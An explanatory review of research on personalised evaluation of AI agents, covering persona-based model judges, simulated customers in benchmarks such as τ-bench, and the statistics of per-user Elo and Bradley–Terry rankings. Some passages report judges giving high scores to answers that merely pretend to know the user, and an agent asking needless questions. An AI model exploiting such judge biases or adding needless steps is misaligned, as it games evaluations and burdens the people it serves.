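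Examples helped more when they came from the person the model was judging for. When He and colleagues used other annotators' examples instead, average agreement was 2.8 points lower on harmlessness and 4.4 points lower on helpfulness. With only one example, the choice of annotator made no difference on harmlessness.

But always guessing the annotator's most frequent answer would have scored about 50% on harmlessness and 47% on helpfulness, neither of which is statistically significantly different from the average version of PersonaJudge. Annotators chose "neutral" for 44% of the harmlessness pairs, while the generic Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge did so for 2%. Some of PersonaJudge's gain may therefore come from learning how often a person declines to choose, rather than what they like.

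The hardest cases came when an annotator disagreed with the majority of the three people who judged the pair. PersonaJudge matched the annotator in 37% of these cases on harmlessness and 36% on helpfulness. He et al. point out that a judge predicting the majority view would score zero. But a judge picking one of the three answers at random would score 33%, so PersonaJudge captured little of what made a person unusual.

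### Answers that only sound personal

A language-model judge can also be asked directly how well an answer fits a user. In *APM*, a benchmark named after "arbitrary preference mappings", Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) show how poorly this can work. They had Qwen 3.5 27B answer 100 ordinary requests without any information about the user. In one condition they told the model to write as if it knew the user well, and in another to write warmly. A much smaller Qwen model also answered the requests, and gpt-oss-120b scored the answers from 1 to 10.

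| | Overall quality | Personalisation, judge has no user data | Personalisation, judge has a random profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 |
| Smaller model | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 |
| "As if it knew the user" | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 |
| Warm answer | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 |

Answers written as if the model had information about the user scored 369% higher on personalisation, even though they were worse overall. The judge also did not separate fit to the user from general quality. It gave the larger model higher personalisation scores than the smaller one, although neither had any information about the user.

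The 369% figure comes from an extreme case in which the judge had no user data either and could only look for signs of familiarity. When the judge had a profile to compare with the answer, the pretence of familiarity raised the score by 12.5%. With a fuller description of an invented person, the score rose from 0.81 to 1.78, but this result is hard to interpret because 0.81 is below the bottom of the stated scale.

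### Reversing the criteria at random

Spohn and colleagues replace the general question about fit with narrow ones, such as how elaborate or casual an answer is. They then decide at random whether the user wants each trait or its opposite. If the judge gives an answer $s$ points out of 10 for being elaborate, a user who wants elaborate answers contributes a score of $s$, and a user who wants the opposite contributes $11 - s$. Both kinds of user are equally common, so an answer that ignores the user has an expected score of

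$$\frac{s + (11 - s)}{2} = 5.5$$

The $s$ cancels, so it doesn't matter whether the judge is too generous, prefers long answers or rewards false familiarity. With this method, all four kinds of answer in the experiment above scored between 5.40 and 5.52.

An agent can beat 5.5 only by giving different answers to different users. Let $s_1$ be the judge's mark for the answer to users who want the trait, and $s_2$ its mark for the answer to those who want the opposite. The average is then

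$$\frac{s_1 + (11 - s_2)}{2} = 5.5 + \frac{s_1 - s_2}{2}$$

For example, suppose an agent scores 8 for elaborateness with the first group and 3 with the second. Subtracting the second score from 11 reverses it to 8, so the average is 8. If the judge overrates elaborateness by one point, the scores become 9 and 4, and the average after reversal is still 8. The method removes this constant bias, but it doesn't correct a judge that can't tell elaborate answers from brief ones and would give both groups similar scores.

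The full benchmark uses ten traits of how users write, such as enthusiastic or anxious, and ten traits of answers, such as persuasive or casual. A random table $M$ links the two. If $a_u$ lists the traits in a user's writing, the user's preferences are $p_u = M a_u$, and an answer $y$ earns

$$r = \sum_j p_{u,j}\, J_j(y)$$

where $J_j(y)$ is the judge's mark for trait $j$. Each entry of $M$ is zero on average and independent of the answer, so an answer that ignores the user has an expected reward of zero. In one version of the table, enthusiastic writers might want persuasive answers, and in another they might want answers that are anything but casual. A personalisation method can't succeed by guessing that enthusiastic people like enthusiastic replies. It has to learn the links from feedback on 4,000 training users and then apply them to 1,000 new users, seeing only two messages from each.

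The best method tested trained a small classifier to choose a style based on the user's messages, and instructed Qwen 3.5 27B to write in that style. Leaving out ties, its answers beat ordinary ones for about 64% of users, a win-to-loss ratio of 1.79. Instructing the model to follow the user's true strongest preference raised the ratio to 2.88, so much of the difficulty lay in working out what the user wanted. Giving the classifier four messages per user instead of two raised its ratio from 1.79 to 2.21.

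APM therefore measures whether a system can use feedback and the way users write to discover what they want. Isolating this ability makes the test a good deal less realistic. People who write briefly may well like brief answers, and a system that assumes so could serve many real users well, but the assumption earns no credit in APM. The users are invented, gpt-oss-120b both wrote their messages and judged the answers, and the preferences concern only style. The judge's bias also cancels out only across many random users. If a real traveller likes elaborate answers and the judge overrates elaborateness, a long generic answer will score too highly for her. The method is therefore useful for comparing ways of personalising, but it can't correct a judge's verdicts for one person.

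### What real users preferred

Real people's choices suggest that judges do overvalue signs of personalisation. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, one with access to the person's stored memories and one without. With ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer that used memories in 38.7% of cases and the other in 41.9%. When the instructions encouraged the model to use memories wherever possible, people preferred the answer with memories in 34.6% of cases and the one without in 49.3%. The researchers had selected pairs in which memories made a large difference, so the results may not hold for ordinary conversations.

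On the 291 pairs where people had a strong preference, they chose the answer with memories 45.0% of the time. A GPT-5.2 judge that could read the memories chose it 67.2% of the time. The judge matched the person's choice in about 58% of cases. Always choosing the answer without memories would have matched it in 55%.

A model trained on human choices reached 72.8%. It had no access to earlier choices by the people it was tested on, so it had learned what people in general like in such answers. More headings and greater length counted most in an answer's favour, and unwarranted assumptions about the user counted against it. A judge can apparently improve a great deal by learning when most people find personalisation unwelcome, without learning much about any one person's taste.

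Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, found a similar gap with a working agent. The agent infers a researcher's interests from papers they select, suggests ways to adapt a report, and then writes it. A model judge given an invented user's profile preferred the personalised suggestions to generic ones more than 90% of the time, but five real users of an early version liked both about equally. In later interviews, 21 researchers found 73% of the agent's output satisfactory. Model judges never predicted these ratings better than always guessing the most common one.

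The interviews also revealed nine kinds of flaw that the automatic tests had missed. Some profiles overstated what a user knew, or generalized from a few of the user's papers to all of their work. A judge that relied on the same profile could easily reward an agent for repeating the mistake.

### Preferences that change or were never formed

Even the person's own label may not be stable. In the memory study, ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer in 51 of them, or 68%. Strong preferences held more often (74%) than slight ones (59%).

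A personalised judge could still exceed 68%. Suppose a person has a fixed preference and expresses it correctly 80% of the time. Two of their judgments on the same case will then agree $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the time, but a judge that knows the fixed preference will match 80% of the person's judgments. But if the preference has changed, a judge relying on old examples will mark an agent down for following the new one. Three days is too short to show how often preferences change. Asking users to repeat some of their judgments would at least show how consistent they are.

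In other cases there may be no preference to predict. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about. They find similar behaviour in PRISM, one of the datasets Dong and colleagues used. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers also compared 683 pairs of nearly identical items, with both items in each pair rated by the same person. In 20% of the pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points.

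Ghafouri and colleagues separate such non-attitudes from preferences that people construct on the spot. One person rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, but keep constructed preferences and interpret them cautiously. Carelessness could also produce inconsistent ratings, so the distinction depends on how the researchers interpret each case. They reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks.

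A person can also be consistent but understand the question differently from others. One user may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a fault in the question, which makes sense when researchers combine many people's ratings. But a personalised judge also has to learn how its user understands the question.

When a user has no preference, there is no correct answer for the judge to predict. If the user has to choose anyway, the judge is scored against a choice that may be random. Letting people answer "neutral", as He and colleagues did, avoids some of this problem. Their annotators used the option at very different rates. Among the ten who judged both helpfulness and harmlessness, those who chose "neutral" more often than others on one tended to do so on the other. On helpfulness, PersonaJudge was much worse at predicting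 the people who chose it most.

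## Simulated users in place of real ones

Personalised judges assess finished work, but many tests also need someone to talk to the agent while it works. An agent handling a refund, for example, has to ask questions, and its next step depends on the answers. Test designers can't write the user's messages in advance, because a message that fits one reply from the agent may make no sense after another. Real people can respond to whatever the agent says, but paying them for every run is expensive. Many interactive benchmarks, including iPrefBench and PersonaLens, therefore use a simulated user, a model that plays the person talking to the agent.

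### One customer and two exchanges

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. The agent has the company's policy and tools for reading and changing the company's database. Another model, originally GPT-4, plays the customer by following an instruction hidden from the agent, and it can't see the agent's tool calls.

In one retail task, a customer called Yusuf Rossi wants to exchange two items from the same order in one go. He wants a full-size keyboard with clicky switches and coloured backlighting, or no backlight if that version is unavailable, and a thermostat that works with Google Home. The shop allows only one exchange per order, so the agent has to gather both requests before it acts.

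| Stage | What happened | How the customer could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | He asked for "a couple of exchanges" without naming the items. | Naming both items would have made it easier to combine them. |
| Identity | He declined to give an email address but gave his name and postcode, and the agent found his account. | A wrong answer could have ended the task here. |
| Keyboard | The coloured version was out of stock. The agent offered a white backlight or none, and he chose none. | Choosing the white one, which was $24 cheaper, would have failed the final check. |
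| Approval | He approved the keyboard exchange, and the agent submitted it alone. | Mentioning the thermostat first might have saved the run. |
| Thermostat | He approved a suitable model, but the tool rejected a second exchange. The agent passed the case to a human colleague. | By this point he could no longer rescue the run. |

A program then compares the database with the one correct outcome, a single exchange covering both items. This database recorded only the keyboard, so the run failed. The full score is

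$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the database is correct and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed. Otherwise each is 0.

The agent was at fault because the policy told it to check that the customer had listed every item. But the fault would probably not have shown if the simulated customer had named both items at once. Yao and colleagues point out that real customers don't know such rules either, so an agent should be able to handle customers who don't.

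They also measure consistency with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at the same task. If $c$ of $n$ runs succeeded, the estimate for that task is

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. The researchers minimised randomness in the agent's replies but let the simulated customer's wording vary, so a low pass^k can mean that the agent copes badly with ordinary variation or that the customer sometimes departs from its instruction.

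### 31 simulators and 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied how real people would behave in the same role. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three people attempting each task. They also had 31 models play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

The models were more polite and wordier than people. GPT-4o is a typical example:

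| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give more information early than real ones did. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5 mini put 43% of its words into its first two messages, compared with 32% for people. In one task, returning an air purifier, a person typed little more than a name and postcode and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o answered in full sentences and finished in three.

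People pushed back more bluntly than the simulated users did. When the agent opened the wrong flight reservation, one person just repeated that it was wrong. GPT-4o, playing the user, apologised, asked for help finding the right one, and told the agent to add bags to another reservation. The statistics on pushback are less reliable than the rest, because a program searched all the messages for certain words, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. The models also differed from one another, and on the 50-task subset GPT-5 mini suggested a different approach less often than people did (8% against 12%).

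The agent succeeded in 63.6% of runs with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that these simulators create an "easy mode" for agents. It succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people than with real people, which the researchers attribute to the models' poor role-playing. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes earlier work in which lower scores with such models exposed weaknesses that cooperative simulators hide. Success rates alone can't show which explanation is right, because an agent can fail either with a realistic simulated customer or with one that gets its instructions wrong.

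The researchers also compared GPT-5.1's ratings with people's ratings of the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher on a three-point scale, and willingness to use it again 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. It rated task success 0.15 points lower.

People judged 70.6% of the runs that failed the database check to be successful. Some of the checks are faulty, but a customer can also be satisfied without noticing that the agent changed the wrong record. A company would want to know both whether the customer was satisfied and whether the database is correct.

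The User-Sim Index combines behaviour, ratings and success rates into a score out of 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek V3.1, scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Asking GPT-5 mini to behave more like a real customer lowered its score from 70.9 to 64.6. It became less polite, as intended, but the share of its messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people.

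### Which people the simulation fits

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the model playing the customer. On the 115 retail tasks, a GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Similarly, in *GAUGE* (2026), a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent's average score fell from 0.32 to 0.21 when GPT-5.4 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the customer. Differences this large could easily change which of two agents looks better if their developers used different simulators.

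Seshadri and colleagues then recruited roughly 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each attempted four of 18 retail tasks. The researchers had chosen three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often GPT-4o succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. They measured the average gap between simulated and human results as

$$\text{gap} = \sum_i w_i\,\lvert h_i - s_i\rvert$$

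where $h_i$ and $s_i$ are the success rates with people and with the simulated customer at level $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of human conversations at that level.

For the American participants, the average gap was 15.1 percentage points. On the hardest tasks, where every simulated run failed, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of runs with people. On moderately difficult tasks, it succeeded in 60% of simulated runs but only 39.0% of runs with people.

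How the researchers chose the tasks probably explains part of the result on the hardest ones. An agent with a 20% chance of success will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time, so some of these tasks would probably have looked easier in a second set of simulated runs too. Chance selection is less likely to explain the overestimate on moderate tasks, because the researchers had not chosen those for an extreme result.

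The simulation matched some groups better than others. Seshadri and colleagues compared white speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

| Participants | Success rate | Average gap from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| Standard American English, aged 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
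| AAVE, aged 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The simulated success rate across the 18 tasks was 50%, which almost matched the real rate for speakers of Standard American English but was more than 10 points too high for speakers of AAVE. The gap between the two groups remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people over 55, at 52.1% versus 33.4%, though only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age group.

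The evidence that simulation fits Indian English speakers especially badly is weaker. Each group of younger participants had only about 27 conversations per difficulty level, so even a perfect simulator could show an average gap of 7 or 8 points by chance. The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

Adjusting the simulated customer narrowed the gap for some groups and widened it for others. Making the customer less polite narrowed the gap by 6.2 points for Indian participants and 4.9 for AAVE speakers, but widened it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the customer an Indian name and a home in Mumbai narrowed the Indian gap by 7.9 points, while a Kenyan name and a home in Nairobi widened the Kenyan gap by 8.6.

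In both this study and the one by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, people played customers rather than pursuing their own goals. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed human conversations and attributed 62.2% of the failures to the user alone, compared with 40.0% for simulated users. Real customers also make mistakes, but they don't have to memorise a description of what someone else wants. The human success rates may therefore underestimate how often real customers with the same needs would succeed.

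### Following the script

A simulated user can behave like a real person but depart from its script. If the model playing Yusuf Rossi leaves out the thermostat, or picks the white-lit keyboard because it is cheaper, it does something a real shopper might do, but the agent would fail the test despite handling the conversation correctly. If the model instead follows every instruction in long, courteous paragraphs, the test runs as designed, but developers learn less about how the agent copes with ordinary customers.

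Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, measure how well simulators follow the script. They had seven models play the user in 375 tasks covering telecoms, airlines, retail and banking, with GPT-5.5 as the agent. Each task has about six criteria drawn from the user's instructions, such as waiting for the agent to ask before giving information. A run counts as faithful only if the user meets all of them:

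$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j}\mathbf{1}\{\text{criterion } j \text{ met in run } i\}$$

The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending on who played the user. In 24.4% of its successful runs, the user had deviated from the script.

The most common problem was that the simulated user gave information too early. In one telecoms run, the simulated customer volunteered a name and phone number before the agent asked. Early disclosures barely changed the success rate, but in successful runs where they occurred, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls on average. The agent therefore got the same credit for doing less of the work the task was supposed to test. The user abandoned or changed the goal less often, but when this happened, the success rate fell by about 52 percentage points.

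The agent's success rate is therefore a poor measure of how well the simulator works. On the telecoms tasks, the agent succeeded 94.7% of the time whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1 mini simulated the user, but Sonnet followed the script in only 47.4% of runs, compared with 73.7% for GPT-4.1 mini.

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the criteria and graded the runs, and it missed some faults. A separate program found 54 telecoms runs in which the simulated user had not taken a required action, such as changing a phone setting. Claude had passed the user on every criterion in 23 of those runs.

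### Expert and inexperienced users

A simulator lets researchers change one trait of the user while keeping the task the same. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 play an expert and an inexperienced user with the same goals. They split each task into subgoals and measured how many the agent achieved, as a share of the total, and how quickly. Progress per turn is $p(T)/T$, where $T$ is the number of turns the agent takes to reach its final progress $p(T)$.

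On easy airline tasks, the GPT-4.1 agent achieved every subgoal in its best runs with both kinds of user, but its progress per turn fell from 0.80 with the expert to 0.50 with the inexperienced user. Some slowing is built into the test because the inexperienced user gives less information in each message.

User expertise could also change which agent came out ahead:

| | GPT-4o mini: expert → inexperienced | Mistral Nemo: expert → inexperienced |
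|---|---|---|
| Easy airline tasks, average progress | 70% → 61% | 87% → 49% |
| ToolSandbox, average progress | 91% → 85% | 72% → 71% |
| ToolSandbox, tasks solved in at least one of eight runs | 89% → 84% | 84% → 92% |

On the airline tasks, Mistral Nemo did better with the expert user and GPT-4o mini did better with the inexperienced one. On ToolSandbox, a set of everyday tasks such as setting reminders, GPT-4o mini solved more tasks at least once with the expert, and Mistral Nemo did so with the inexperienced user. But ToolSandbox had only 37 tasks here, so those leads amount to two or three tasks, and GPT-4o mini made more average progress with both users. The airline scores seem to come from only five tasks. These results support testing agents with more than one kind of user, but they don't show which agent real beginners should choose.

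### Standing in for one person

A simulator can match people on average and still misrepresent the person it is supposed to play. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether existing and new measures detect ten faults planted in simulated users, such as changing the goal or approving broken work. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none, and three other sets of measures each detected five or six. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but they had also chosen the faults.

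They then had six simulators replay 351 sessions in which real users had asked agents to make things such as apps and designs. No single simulator was best at all three of ranking the agents, matching users overall, and preserving each user's goals, requirements and manner. The simulator that was best at ranking the nine agents had a Kendall correlation of 0.67 with the ranking from real users' reactions, which means it put six of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order if there were no ties. One user had asked for a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered image files and another only wrote prompts for making them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results "perfect".

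It can also be impossible to know what the real person would have done. One user wanted a YouTube channel and chose alternate history as its topic, apparently from the agent's suggestions. In the replay, the simulated user chose digital mysteries, and the researchers' judge marked this as a major change of goal. The real user might also have chosen something else if the agent had made different suggestions.

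For a personalised evaluation, the simulator has to reproduce a particular user's preferences, how she talks and what she will tolerate. In iPrefBench, the simulated user kept answering Claude Sonnet 5's needless questions when a real user might have given up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) notes that the τ-bench customer ends the conversation only when its goal is satisfied. An evaluation with simulated users like these could favour an agent that the real person would find too irritating to use.

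Using the simulator as a judge too can add errors. *PRISM-X* (2026) separates the two roles by giving GPT-4o the profiles of real participants in a study of personalised models. In one condition, GPT-4o ranks the models after reading a participant's own conversations. In the other, it holds new conversations with the models and then ranks them. The second condition is closer to replacing the participant, but GPT-4o has to guess both what she would say and what she would prefer.

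### What simulation can support

Simulated users are good for finding faults. An agent that exchanges Yusuf Rossi's keyboard without checking for other items has broken the shop's policy, even if a real customer would have spoken differently. Developers can rerun the case after fixing the agent. They can also use simulation to compare two versions of an agent, provided the difference is large and holds with several simulators that follow the script. But agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may all be more patient than real users.

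Developers need real people to find out how often an agent will succeed once deployed, whether customers will be satisfied, and whether it works equally well for speakers of different dialects. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend testing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain to see whether the agents' ranking holds. Choosing an agent for a particular person requires that person to take part in the second stage, because other people's conversations can't be used to find where the simulator misrepresents that person.

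## Ranking agents for one person: how much data it takes

Suppose a traveller gives several agents the same task, looks at two results at a time and picks the one she prefers. A rating method, usually Elo or Bradley–Terry, then turns her choices into a ranking. With 20 agents, both methods need far more comparisons than most people will ever make.

### Elo and Bradley–Terry

Elo comes from chess. Every competitor starts with the same rating, say 1000, and the ratings imply a chance that A beats B:

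$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. After each vote, A's rating changes to

$$R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

where $S_A$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets how far one vote can move a rating. B's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. With $K = 32$, three votes on three agents might go like this:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
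|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| A beats B | 1016 | 984 | 1000 |
| B beats C | 1016 | 1000.7 | 983.3 |
| C beats A | 998.5 | 1000.7 | 1000.8 |

Each agent has won once and lost once, but C finishes first and A last. If the vote between A and B had come last, A would have finished first and B last. Giving recent games more weight makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline.

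The Bradley–Terry model assumes that strengths are fixed and fits all the votes at once, so their order doesn't matter. Each competitor has a positive strength $\beta$, with

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\beta_A}{\beta_A+\beta_B}$$

and the estimates are the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. For the three votes above, all three strengths are equal. Now suppose A beats B in 3 of 4 votes, B beats C in 3 of 4, and A beats C in 9 of 10. Strengths of 9, 3 and 1 fit all three results exactly. On the Elo scale, that puts A about 191 points above B, and B the same distance above C. Setting $\beta = 10^{R/400}$ turns one formula into the other, so the two methods estimate the same thing.

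LMSYS launched Chatbot Arena with Elo ratings and switched to Bradley–Terry in December 2023 because it had the full history of votes and most models don't change (*Chatbot Arena*, 2023). With more than 130,000 votes, the two methods produced almost the same ranking.

### 115 voters and the overall ranking

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, applied both methods to individual users. They used LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023), which contains 33,000 conversations with 20 chat models from April to June 2023. Of its 13,383 users, 115 had voted at least 25 times, and these 115 averaged 59 queries each. They ranked the models separately for each of these users and compared each ranking with the overall one, leaving out models the user had never judged. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order,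 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse order.

| Correlation with the overall ranking | Elo | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Average user | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Range | −0.32 to 0.90 | −0.55 to 0.75 |
| Users below 0.5 | 80 of 115 | 108 of 115 |

Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that overall rankings fail to capture most users' preferences and that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading for model selection". Their data are about chatbots from 2023, so their conclusions may not apply to agents that carry out long tasks.

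The Bradley–Terry figure is hard to believe. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), which covers much the same period, rates GPT-4 at 1227 and LLaMA-13B at 826. By the Elo formula, GPT-4 would win 91% of votes between them. Votes from thousands of people could hardly be so lopsided if the typical person's preferences were unrelated to the overall order.

### What noise alone would do

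Users with identical preferences would still get different rankings, because each casts only a few votes on each model. The paper has no baseline for this effect, but a rough one is easy to calculate.

Each vote involves two models, so 59 votes give 118 appearances, or 5.9 for each of the 20 models. If each vote is about as unpredictable as a coin toss, the standard error of a model's win rate is

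$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{5.9}} \approx 0.21$$

The next step is to find how much the models' true win rates differ. Converting the 20 ratings that LMSYS published into average win rates against the other 19 models gives a standard deviation, $\tau$, of about 0.14. The noise in a typical user's win rates is therefore larger than the real differences between the models. If everyone had the same preferences, a user's win rates would correlate with the true ones at about

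$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}} = \frac{0.14}{\sqrt{0.14^2+0.206^2}} \approx 0.56$$

| Votes by one user | Appearances per model | Standard error | Expected correlation if everyone agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 59 | 5.9 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| 380 (the most active user) | 38 | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| 540 | 54 | 0.07 | 0.90 |

With a spread of 0.13 instead of 0.14, the correlations for 25 and 59 votes would be 0.38 and 0.53. The measured Elo average of 0.43 lies between them. Most of the 115 users probably gave fewer than 59 votes, because a few very active users raise the average number of votes. So 0.43 is close to what the study would have found if all the users had wanted the same thing.

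This calculation is rough. Ties make votes less noisy than coin tosses, which would raise the expected correlation. But it would be lowered by some models appearing less often or meeting stronger opponents, and by Elo's dependence on the order of the votes. The calculation also doesn't prove that the users agreed. Dividing 0.43 by 0.56 suggests that a typical user's true ranking correlates with the overall one at about 0.77, which leaves room for real differences, although the same division at 25 votes leaves no room for them.

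Gârbacea and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.39 to 0.48 for the average Elo correlation. The interval covers the uncertainty from having only 115 users, but not the noise within each user's ranking. That noise lowers the average, and adding more users with equally few votes would narrow the interval without correcting it. The wide range between users is also weak evidence that their tastes differ, since with 20 models chance alone would scatter the correlations by nearly 0.2 either side of the average. Some of the users with negative correlations may have unusual tastes, but these data are too noisy to show which ones.

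### Undefeated models

Bradley–Terry gives no usable strength estimate for a model that never loses. If A had won all 14 of its votes in the earlier example, a strength of 90 would fit better than 9, and 900 would fit better still. The best-fitting strength is therefore infinite (*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, 2021). *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives the exact condition for finite estimates, which is that however the models are divided into two groups, each group has beaten the other at least once. When the votes don't meet this condition, fitting software may stop at a large number that depends on its settings.

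A Bradley-Terry fit has no finite rating for a model that wins or loses all its votes, which often happens in small samples. Based on the published ratings, GPT-4 would win about 78% of its votes, so more than a fifth of users who judged it six times would never see it lose. Even an average model that appears three times has a one-in-four chance of winning or losing all three, if there are no ties. Leaving out models that a user never judged doesn't solve this. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) adjusts the data so that a single solution always exists. Elo avoids the problem because, with $K = 32$, no vote can move a rating by more than 32 points.

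The gap between 0.43 and 0.04 may well arise because one person casts too few votes to estimate the models' strengths. Elo and Bradley–Terry nearly agreed when LMSYS had plenty of votes. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest instead that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences, while Elo smooths them towards the overall ranking. That is less likely, because each user's Elo ratings start at 1000 for every model, so any smoothing pulls them towards equality rather than towards the overall ranking.

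Even so, noise doesn't fully explain a figure as low as 0.04. An undefeated model should still rank near the top, and it usually is one of the better ones. There may have been another problem in how the software calculated the scores.

### Finding real differences

One way to separate taste from noise is to split a user's votes into two random halves, rank the models from each half and correlate the two rankings. If the halves correlate at $r$, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of all the votes together:

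$$\text{reliability} = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

The square root of the reliability is roughly the ceiling on how well any other ranking, even a perfect one, could be expected to correlate with this user's. Under the assumptions above, the two halves of 59 votes would correlate at 0.19, which gives a reliability of 0.32 and a ceiling of 0.56, the same as before. If users' correlations with the overall ranking are clearly below their ceilings, their tastes probably differ from the average.

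The overall ranking can even predict half of a user's votes better than the other half of her votes does, because it contains much less noise. In this example, the correlations would be 0.43 for the overall ranking and 0.19 for her other votes. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found a real case of this when ranking survey questions by how much ideological groups differed on them. Rankings from two halves of the respondents correlated at 0.35, while a model's predictions correlated with the ranking from one half at 0.47. Someone with few votes may therefore choose better by following the general leaderboard than her own record.

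A permutation test is more direct. The researcher shuffles the votes among users, keeping each user's number of votes and the pairs of models they judged, then recalculates everyone's ranking. Repeating this many times gives the average correlation to expect if it made no difference who cast which vote. A real average well below the shuffled ones would be evidence of personal taste. The 2023 dataset includes an anonymous ID for each user, so Gârbacea and colleagues could have run both tests.

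*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for groups, using about 89,000 decisive votes on 52 models. Rankings from votes in a single language separated the models much more sharply than rankings from random groups of votes. This is better evidence of real differences than the individual correlations, though it may partly reflect how well each model writes the language. The researchers also tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, which favours small groups.

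Moondra and colleagues also report that about 72% of decisive votes (their summary says nearly two thirds) cancelled out, meaning that each vote for one model over another was matched by an opposite vote. This could happen even if everyone had the same taste. If everyone preferred the same model but picked it only 64% of the time, 72% of the votes would cancel. They acknowledge that they can't separate differences between users from noise in one user's votes, because their data don't identify the voters.

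The most convincing evidence that people's tastes differ would come from having several people judge the same pairs of answers and then judge some of them again later. In the study of ChatGPT memories, people preferred the same answer only 68% of the time after three days. Two people with identical tastes would probably agree about that often, so only a lower rate of agreement between people would suggest that their tastes differ. Existing Arena votes can't be used for this test because each prompt receives a single vote, as *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes.

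Repeated votes from each user also matter for the overall ranking. Suppose 60% of users choose A over B 85% of the time, and the other 40% choose B 98% of the time. A wins 52% of all the votes, but B's supporters have much stronger preferences, so averaging every user's Elo gap puts B about 90 points ahead. Earlier work proved that one vote per user can fail to identify the model with the higher average, however many users vote. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) builds on that work and proves that the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between two models' averages. In one set of the paper's simulations, the method that needed the fewest votes used between 1 and 2.24 on average per user and task.

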